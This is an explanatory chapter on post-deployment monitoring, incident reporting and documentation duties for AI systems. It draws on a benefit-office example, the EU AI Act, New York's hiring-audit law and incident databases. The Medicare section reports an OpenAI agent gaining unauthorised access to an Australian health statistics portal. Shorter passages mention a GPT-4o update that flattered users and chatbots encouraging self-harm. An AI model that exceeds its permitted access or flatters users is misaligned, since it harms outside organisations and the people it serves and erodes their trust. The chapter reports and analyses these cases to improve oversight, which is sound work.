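When an alarm goes off or a claimant complains, somebody at the benefit office has to decide what to do about the software and the people it may have harmed. Suppose a woman complains in March that the office refused her claim after recording twice her real income. The office could respond in six steps:

1. Check the finding. A caseworker runs her payslips through the software again and gets the same wrong figure.
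2. Limit the harm. Caseworkers calculate income by hand before they refuse any more claims.
3. Find the cause. The logs show that the software started counting two-page payslips twice after an update on 24 February.
4. Decide whether to continue, restrict, repair or withdraw the software.
5. Tell those affected. The office writes to everyone whose payslip was counted twice, including the people who never complained, and pays what it owes them.
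6. Update the deployment document.

An office sometimes has to limit the harm before it checks the finding. Suppose pausing the system would delay 20 payments a week by three days, while a real fault would cause ten wrong refusals a week. If there is a 50% chance that the fault is real, a pause prevents five wrong refusals a week on average. The office should accept the delays, because it can easily undo a pause but may not be able to undo an eviction that follows a wrong refusal.

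The update is only part of the cause. The office's fixed dataset contained no two-page payslips, so the new version passed its test. Caseworkers then signed refusals without opening the documents. If the provider repairs the software and nothing else changes, the next fault of this kind will also go undetected.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The alarm was due to chance, or the fault harms nobody | Staff dismiss the same warning again next time |
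| Restrict | The fault affects cases that staff can recognise | Some affected cases look normal |
| Repair | Somebody knows the cause and can test the correction | The repair creates a new fault, as in Amsterdam |
| Withdraw | The harm is serious and nobody can explain it, or the old process was better | The old process has faults of its own |

Withdrawing a system also requires people who can do the work in its place. If calculating an income by hand takes 20 minutes, 2,000 claims a month need about 670 hours, or four to five full-time staff. An office that no longer has those staff can't withdraw the software quickly, even if the evidence against it is strong. The document should state who would take over and how soon.

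### A sample changelog

A changelog is a dated list of what the organisation learned and what it did as a result. These entries are invented.

| Date | Evidence | Decision | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | One complaint; a caseworker reproduced the error | Calculate income by hand before any refusal | Appeals manager |
| 12 March | Version 4.2 counted payslips twice in 39 claims: 11 refused, 28 underpaid | Restrict: calculate all incomes from two-page payslips by hand; write to all 39 claimants and pay them by 20 March | Director |
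| 2 April | Version 4.3 read 250 out of 250 two-page payslips correctly | Resume use; recheck 50 such claims a month until July | Director |
| 2 July | No double counting in 150 rechecked claims | End the extra checks; add two-page payslips to the fixed dataset | Head of claims checking |

The extra checks after 2 April are worthwhile because 250 correct results are compatible with an error rate of about 1%. The log should also include decisions to do nothing, and the reasons for them, so that a later reader can see whether the office ignored a warning.

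### Setting triggers in advance

An update trigger is an event or threshold, set in advance, that requires the organisation to review the system and its document. The Reward Reports template by Gilbert and colleagues gives as examples a metric crossing a critical safety threshold and a demand for an audit from a stakeholder group with the power to make one. The benefit office could use four kinds of trigger.

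| Trigger | Rule | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Eight or more complaints about income figures in a month | The appeals manager reads them all within five working days |
| Change of version | The provider announces an update, or repeat tests give different answers | Staff rerun the fixed dataset before using the results |
| New user group | A kind of claim that nobody has tested exceeds 5% of the month's total | Caseworkers handle these claims by hand until staff have tested 250 of them |
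| Request by a stakeholder body | Four of the 12 members of the claimants' panel ask for a review | The director publishes a written answer within 20 working days |

Lowering the complaints threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the office normally gets four complaints a month about income figures, and they arrive independently. A threshold of eight a month would give a false alarm about every 20 months and take about two months to detect a doubling of the true rate. Raising the threshold to ten would reduce false alarms to one every ten years, but detecting the doubling would take three or four months. Reading eight complaints takes an afternoon, so the lower threshold is better. A single complaint about an eviction should lead to a review at once.

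The rule for when the panel can require a review needs similar thought. If it called for a majority vote, the two disabled members of a panel of 12 could rarely obtain a review. But if any member could demand one at any time, staff might have little time for other work.

### Fixed thresholds and judgement

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that they make bad results hard to explain away. A manager who sees rent arrears reach 17% can blame a bad winter, but this is harder after signing a document that set the limit at 16%. Thresholds also give outsiders a limit to check the results against.

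However, people can only set thresholds for harms they have anticipated. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it approved the GPT-4o update. Staff can also meet a threshold without solving the problem, for example by recording complaints as "enquiries". A threshold can also fall between 15.9% and 16.1%, although one result is hardly better than the other.

A sensible compromise is to let any caseworker ask for a review without figures to support the request, but to always hold one when a figure exceeds the limit, even if staff judge it unnecessary. Exceeding the limit would not decide the outcome, since the director might find that arrears rose just as much among claimants whom nobody checked. For the worst harms, the office should also pause the system automatically, because a review takes time.

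### What complaints catch

The woman with the two-page payslip found a fault that no metric was designed to detect. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that people who deal with a system are good at finding such "unknown unknowns", and considers users' unstructured feedback essential to OpenAI's decision to withdraw its April 2025 update. Complaints can also describe consequences that logs don't record, such as a claimant borrowing from a loan shark because her payment was nine days late.

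Complaints are much worse at showing how common a problem is. In the example, one complaint led to the discovery of 39 errors. People can't complain about a system they don't know exists, and they rarely complain about small losses. If the software cost 5,000 claimants £2 a month each, they would lose £120,000 a year in total, and perhaps none of them would complain.

Other industries have tried to make reporting easier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to government systems for reporting adverse events in medicine, aviation and road vehicles. Some allow anonymous or confidential reports, and the aviation systems offer limited immunity from enforcement to people who voluntarily report safety problems. An office could similarly promise not to discipline caseworkers who report their own mistakes with the software. That would probably bring in more reports, though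 it could also protect careless caseworkers.

### Public incident databases

Two public databases collect reports about many AI systems. Editors compile the AI Incident Database, mostly from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also covers potential dangers. Such databases now list thousands of incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). They capture only a fraction of all harms, and are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow, widely spread ones.

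An entry in the AI Incident Database describes how a former contractor for an Australian state agency uploaded a spreadsheet containing personal and health information to ChatGPT in March 2025. The upload may have affected up to 3,000 people. The agency told the public on 6 October, almost seven months later. Deployers can learn from the entry what to forbid and what a slow disclosure looks like.

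The number of entries is much less informative, because an entry about a minor outage counts as much as one about a death. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), an AI-written entry in the monitor, describes about four hours of failed uploads that caused only inconvenience.

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, to make reports easier to compare. A shared form helps regulators in different countries recognise the same kind of event. But Mengesha and colleagues observe that there is still no agreed way to analyse incident data or compare them over time.

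### Why rising counts can mislead

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses of the system × share of uses that cause harm × share of harms that somebody reports

Suppose the benefit office's chatbot becomes more popular and more accurate, and the office adds a "report a problem" button.

| | Last spring | This spring |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that harm someone | 1% | 0.6% |
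| Harmful conversations | 200 | 300 |
| Share of these that lead to a complaint | 5% | 15% |
| Complaints | 10 | 45 |

Complaints about the office's chatbot rose by 350%, although each conversation became 40% less likely to cause harm. If the office removed the complaint button, complaints would fall and the chatbot would seem to have improved.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate use and harm separately. They start with a precise question of the form "Among these people, who are exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm in this period?" They then place the answer in one of four categories:

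- Escalating: harm per use is rising and use is not falling.
- Mitigating: use is rising but harm per use is not.
- Concentrating: use is falling but harm per use is not.
- Receding: harm per use is falling and use is not rising.

If the evidence is too weak to establish a trend, they classify it as unknown, which avoids treating missing data as proof of safety. The chatbot would count as mitigating. That describes the software fairly but could falsely reassure readers, since 100 more conversations caused harm than the year before. The office should report the total number of harmful conversations as well as the rate.

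The researchers' example shows how fragile the totals are. They asked in how many conversations per year chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on figures that OpenAI had published about its users. A company can therefore change the total far more by releasing a statistic than by changing its chatbot.

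### Finding patterns in individual reports

A database devoted to one system can support stronger conclusions, because its operator knows who uses the system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the people the system covers. If the first share is at least β times the second, then:

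group's risk of harm ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ b

Here b is the highest possible ratio of the group's reports per harm to the average. Suppose disabled people make up 20% of the benefit office's claimants but 35% of those who complain, so β is 35/20, or 1.75. If they file at most 25% more complaints per harm than average, b is 1.25, and their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

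The average includes disabled claimants. If their risk is 1.4 times the average, everyone else's must be 0.9 times the average, so disabled claimants are at least 1.56 times as likely to suffer harm as other claimants.

This result depends on having enough complaints. If 14 of 40 came from disabled people, the 95% interval for their share would run from 22% to 51%, which is consistent with no extra risk. With 140 of 400, the interval would run from 30% to 40%, and even the lower end would imply a risk about 1.2 times the average. Dai and colleagues use tests that, like the betting test, stay valid however often the office checks the data. On data about mortgages and vaccine side effects, their method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data first used to identify them.

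The method's weak point is that nobody can calculate b from the reports alone. If disabled claimants were 75% more likely to complain about the same harm, perhaps because a charity helps them, that would explain the whole difference. The method can also miss groups that rarely complain, such as the claimants who seldom appealed because the office's letters were not in their first language. The office should use this test to decide where to look, then check random files from the group it flags and from groups that rarely complain.

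### England's exam grades

Complaints can also force a public body to withdraw a system before anyone has measured its errors. In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model based largely on each school's past results. About 39% of the resulting grades were lower than the teachers' grades. After students protested, Ofqual withdrew the model's results four days after publishing them, and each student received the higher of the two grades.

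Ofqual had published a long technical report on results day, so the record was unusually full. The report explained the method, compared groups of students and tested the model on the 2019 exams. But teachers had not ranked students in 2019, so the test used rankings from the real exam marks, which made the task easier than it was in 2020. Nobody could tell from the record how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because students had not sat the 2020 exams.

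The protests didn't settle that question either. Teachers' grades were much higher overall than those of earlier years, so many were probably too generous. The complaints did show that students would not accept a grade limited by the results of older pupils at their school. Ofqual could have learned that by asking some students before it chose the method.

### Late disclosure of the Medicare breach

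A system may harm people who have no connection with the organisation that runs it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was not using the agent and learned of the breach only when OpenAI wrote to it. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

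| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency informs the national cyber security centre | 88 |
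| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay. The next 29 days are harder to justify, because the company knew about the breach and the agency could not yet protect itself. Albanese also objected that OpenAI had sent its notice to a public mailbox. OpenAI should have made sure that a senior official knew, because although the mailbox was meant for security tips and was a reasonable place for a stranger to report a flaw, OpenAI's own agent had used this one.

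The government was also slow, as its staff took nine days to pass the news from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The same story dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the official transcript does. An incident database that copied this date would make the delay look much shorter.

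The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and set up a taskforce. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That judgement rests on investigations after the event, and for 83 days nobody in the government could check whether it was true.

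On 16 September, between its email and the public announcement, OpenAI published a voluntary system for disclosing its models' misbehaviour (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

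The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit this new kind of incident. One of its 18 recommendations was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 in November, but this created no new duty to report (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

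A deployer can avoid some of these delays by contract. The benefit office could require its provider to telephone a named manager within 24 hours of suspecting a serious fault, and to send the known facts within three days even if the investigation is unfinished. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, but the office can correct them in the changelog. Such a contract would not require the provider to warn outsiders such as Services Australia, so a provider whose agents can reach other organisations' computers also needs a way to contact those organisations quickly.

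## What the law requires and what organisations publish

The benefit office's provider has to telephone within 24 hours only if it agrees to that in the contract, but the law sets minimum duties that no contract can remove. In the EU, most of these duties come from the AI Act, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July 2026. The Act's main recording duties apply to high-risk systems. These include the systems in Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits software, and certain regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

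| Record | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Regulators and certifying bodies, when they ask |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployers |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Regulator |
| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Provider | Regulators, as part of the technical documentation |
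| Serious incident report (Article 73) | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Regulator |

None of these goes to the people the system makes decisions about. They have a right to know that a high-risk system is involved, and a separate right to an explanation.

### What providers must record

A provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system and keep it up to date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, includes Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain at a minimum. The provider must explain what it designed the system to optimise and what it assumed about the people concerned. It must describe where its training data came from, keep dated test reports signed by the people responsible, and state how accurate the system is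 for particular groups. It must also list the unintended outcomes it can foresee.

Annex IV would have required the maker of the hospital software to document its decision to predict costs and the reasons for it. A regulator could then have asked whether sicker patients always cost more. But Annex IV does not require anyone to test that decision against what patients need, so the maker could still have tested for discrimination by comparing predicted costs with actual costs, and the software would have passed.

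Deployers don't receive this file. The instructions they get must state the system's accuracy and the conditions that could lower it, but must give its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". A provider may decide that giving those results isn't appropriate, so the benefit office should ask for them in the contract.

Smaller companies can give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and certifying bodies must accept. This makes sense for a firm with ten staff and no lawyer, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do, because a small firm can sell software to every benefit office in a country.

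### What deployers must record

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

- follow the instructions, and give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it if using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them and other law allows
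- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them

Employers must also tell their workers before using such a system on them, and public bodies must not use one that is missing from the EU's database.

Six months of logs are enough for the office's figures on rent arrears but not for its yearly totals for small groups, so the office should save the counts for those groups before it deletes the logs.

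The rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the closest thing in the Act to a deployment document. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that shortlists applicants with software does not need one, but a public job agency does. The table compares the six required elements with the benefit office's own record.

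| Article 27 requires | The benefit office could comply by writing | A deployment document would add |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the system is used | Caseworkers check the 200 highest-scoring claims | What the old process achieved |
| The period and frequency of use | Monthly, from January | The date of the next review |
| The groups likely to be affected | Claimants, their children and landlords | Results for each group of claimants |
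| The specific risks of harm | A check may make the rent late | 12% of checked claimants were behind on rent before launch |
| How people oversee the system | A caseworker reads each file | How often caseworkers overrule the software |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including complaints | Claimants can appeal | The threshold for a review, and how long appeals take |

An office could fill in the middle column truthfully without measuring anything. It must send the completed template to the regulator before first use and update the information if it considers that something has changed. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider made. This saves work, but a provider's assessment won't cover local conditions such as a shortage of cheap flats in one county.

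The 2026 amendment reduces the work. Deployers can refer to their data-protection assessment where it already covers a point, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must produce a questionnaire with an automated tool. Cutting duplication is sensible, but automation is riskier, and Gebru and colleagues warned about it for datasheets.

### Monitoring plans and incident reports

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Deployers may supply some of the data. The stated purpose is to check that the system still complies with the Act, a narrower aim than finding out how it affects people.

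The provider must follow a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to impose a common template for these plans by February 2026. The amendment kept the plan compulsory but removed that power, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations, but a regulator comparing recruitment tools may now receive plans that measure different things. The voluntary template could still help if it includes a few common figures for every provider to report, such as error rates by group, and leaves the rest open.

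Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system caused or probably caused it. The table lists the deadlines.

| Incident | Days after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 |

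The first report can be incomplete. The provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that wants to repair the system quickly should therefore report first and keep a copy of the faulty version.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Australian Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to the agency. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and access to aggregated statistics might not count as a serious incident. Article 73 requires the report to go to a regulator, so even a report made on time might not have reached the agency that needed to fix the vulnerability.

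Many harms that matter to claimants would not clearly qualify either. When the benefit office's software counted payslips twice, 11 people lost benefits they were owed. Lawyers could argue about whether that breached a law protecting fundamental rights. A late payment that puts someone in debt is even less likely to qualify. The office's changelog should record both harms, whether or not they qualify.

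### When each duty starts

The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which cover classification, documentation and deployers' duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

| Type of system | Articles 11 and 26 | Articles 72 and 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 (also Article 27) | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
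| Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably August 2028 in practice |
| Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Only through each industry's own laws | Only through each industry's own laws |

Most secondary sources give August 2026 as the formal start date for the monitoring and incident-reporting duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date, as did the European Commission when it issued draft guidance on incident reports before the amendment. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives it for both articles. A second Digital Policy Alert entry describes the amendment as bringing the two duties forward for products in Section A of Annex I. The old text delayed the classification of those products,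 and "the corresponding obligations", until August 2027. The new text omits "the corresponding obligations" and postpones only the named sections.

Read literally, both articles already apply. But a provider could object that no system is classified as high-risk yet, as a deployer could under Article 86, which is in the same chapter. The exemption for systems already on the market is another obstacle to applying them, since it generally covers every system on sale today.

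The later dates seem more likely to be right, especially as lawmakers gave the Commission until September 2027 to explain what a monitoring plan should contain. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent rules for machinery, including rules on monitoring and incident reporting, that apply by 2 August 2028.

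### When the deployer lacks the provider's information

A deployer takes on a provider's duties, even unintentionally, if it sells the system under its own name, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the benefit office adapts a general chatbot to decide claims, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must document a model that it didn't build.

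The amended Article 25 requires the original company to give the office technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Companies that refuse can be fined. But this requirement does not apply if the original company clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The office would then still have all its own duties but no right to the documents, so it should read the chatbot's terms before building anything.

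An ordinary customer has only the instructions for use and whatever its contract adds. It can fill some gaps by testing. The office, for example, can run the income software on 250 of its own unusual claims without knowing how the provider trained it, but it can't find out whether the training data included people like its claimants. If the provider won't say, the document should read "the provider declined to say, 4 May" and name the person who asked, because a blank wouldn't show that anyone had asked. If the missing fact concerns one of the worst harms, such as eviction, the office should not buy the software.

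Regulators can demand the provider's full documentation and training data, and even the source code if other checks prove insufficient. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the regulator when they need them for their work. A rejected applicant can't read the provider's file herself, but anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the regulator.

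### US federal agencies and the Dutch register

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" uses, in which a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to document that they met seven minimum practices:

- testing before launch
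- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for staff
- human oversight
- a way to appeal
- consultation with users and the public

An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum improves on Article 27 by requiring agencies to monitor effects as well as predict them. It is weaker on fairness, because it no longer separately requires agencies to look for discrimination and reduce it, as the 2024 memorandum it replaced did. Agencies also write their own assessments and grant their own waivers, so it matters a lot whether outsiders can read them.

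Public registers are meant to give outsiders that chance. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes systems that public bodies use, but its entry for Amsterdam's welfare model still contains favourable claims the city made before its failed pilot. A register could prevent this by requiring a date and a supporting test for each performance claim, and by requiring organisations that withdraw a system to state why. The EU's database will face the same problem, since public deployers must enter their high-risk systems in it.

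### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law that requires companies to publish fairness results. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get the tools independently audited every year. They must publish a summary that includes selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, and it doesn't require audits to cover age or disability.

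*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched for these audits at 391 employers and found them at 18, or about 5%.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, for instance as giving the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and they don't have to publish their reasons. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. Calculating the compliance rate would require knowing how many employers use covered tools, and nobody outside the companies knows that.

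| If this share of the 391 had a covered tool | This many should have published | So this share of them did |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 25% | 98 | 18% |
| 80% | 313 | 6% |

The last row roughly matches the surveys of how many US employers use AI in hiring, but many of the tools they use may fall outside the definition. Employers' discretion over whether a tool is covered probably also makes the published results look better than the unpublished ones, because an employer whose audit turns out badly can ask its lawyers whether the tool is covered and withhold the results if they say it isn't.

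Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Researchers now have many more audits to study, but they can't tell from the collection whether compliance improved, because it doesn't include the number of organisations required to publish audits.

A published audit may not describe the employer that published it, because the city's rules let employers share an audit based on pooled data. Suppose ten employers each have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. Nine select 20% of each group, and the tenth selects 20% of men but 10% of women. The pooled selection rate is 19% for women and 20% for men, a ratio of 0.95. A woman applying to the tenth employer would see that ratio, although the employer's own is 0.5.

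The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

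Waiting for complaints was a poor way to enforce this law, because many applicants don't know that a tool scored them. The law could require every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why it doesn't need one. This would cost little for employers with no tools, and publishing neither document would then be a breach in itself.

### What model developers publish

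Companies that build general-purpose models also publish reports, mostly by choice. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the later sources 2.64.

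Part of this gap is expected, because a researcher who publishes a study of bias has chosen that topic and will describe it thoroughly, while a release report has to cover everything. But outsiders can't fill in everything developers leave out. They can test a model for bias, but can't find out who labelled its training data or what those people earned. Developers' reporting also declined for a time before partly recovering, so a new model's report isn't necessarily fuller than an old one's.

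Developers told the researchers in interviews that they gave this work low priority unless it helped to sell the product or a regulator required it. That is a good reason for buyers to ask for results for each group. A large customer that won't sign without them changes the developer's priorities in a way that another voluntary format does not.

The study covers evaluations of models but not how models affect people and society once organisations use them, on which there is even less evidence. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the index had changed its questions and added companies. The use and impact of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

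Earlier documents had a similar gap. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Many of these models were experiments that nobody used for decisions about people, so the result is better evidence of how developers document models than of harm. But a deployer that builds on a shared model inherits the gaps in its documentation.

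### Whether anyone uses the documents

Documentation is worthwhile only if it changes what someone does. Early research on FactSheets, IBM's documentation format, was mostly about the people who write them. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2020), Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed developers and asked teams to produce FactSheets. They learned what makes FactSheets hard to write and what different readers want from them, but did not test whether a buyer who has one chooses a better system.

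For *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Boyd reports that the eleven who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The group was small, though, and an engineer who mentions a problem in a study may still use the data at work.

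In an experiment on a live website, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. Good documentation may therefore attract users, which would give developers a commercial reason to write it. The result doesn't show that users chose more suitable models, since a card that warned people away from a bad model would have reduced its downloads.

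Researchers could run a better test at low cost by asking people who buy software for public bodies to choose a screening tool, and giving half of them a document that discloses a serious flaw in the cheapest one. If 20% of buyers would reject that tool without the document and 40% with it, a test with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also vary the document's length, because a flaw disclosed on page 60 may have no more effect than an undisclosed one.

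The claim that documents improve buyers' decisions is plausible but unproven until someone runs such a test. The case that they help their writers is somewhat stronger. Boyd's engineers noticed more when they had prompts, and someone who has to enter a baseline for rent arrears must first find out what the baseline is.

### Outside assurance

An organisation that writes its own record has reasons to make itself look good. The AI Act does little to counter this for the systems discussed here. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside certifying bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition software. Providers of recruitment and benefits software check their own compliance.

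Voluntary audits can fill the gap, but an auditor's independence depends on who hires it. Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the next contract if they are strict. An auditor may also benefit from wider demand for audits, as with the Barcelona audit. The amended Act has a better arrangement for a limited set of systems under the AI Office. When one of these systems needs outside assessment, the Commission appoints the assessor and can remove it for poor work, while the provider pays. National regulators could use the same arrangement for benefits software.

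What the assessor examines matters as much as who pays for the assessment. Reading the document can establish only that it is complete, so the assessor should also trace some figures back to the original files. If one figure in ten is wrong, checking 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one error. The method that Kim and colleagues tested adds interviews with affected people, who may know about harms the files don't record.

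Even a modest audit may cost a small charity more than the software. Twenty charities that use the same product could share one assessor, who would examine the product once and then visit a few of them to see how staff use it. The charities not visited would still have to check their own procedures.

### When forms replace care

The most serious objection to all these duties is that they may make organisations worse, because staff who are filling in questionnaires have less time to telephone claimants, and a manager can mistake a finished form for a solved problem. The history of US environmental impact statements shows that this danger is real. The benefit office could complete every document the AI Act requires and still not know whether its checks make people late with their rent.

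However, scrapping the forms would not get the telephone calls made, and an office under pressure would probably drop both. A written record also lets other people notice neglect from the blank entries, as in the Reward Report on Meta's chatbot.

The better response is to make the forms shorter and harder to complete from a desk. Anyone can write "we take fairness seriously" without checking anything, whereas "122 of 1,186 correct claims from disabled people" requires somebody to count. The office could review its document once a year and ask who used each entry and what decision it affected. It should delete entries that nobody used, unless the law requires them or they guard against a rare but serious harm. The time saved would cover some of the calls.
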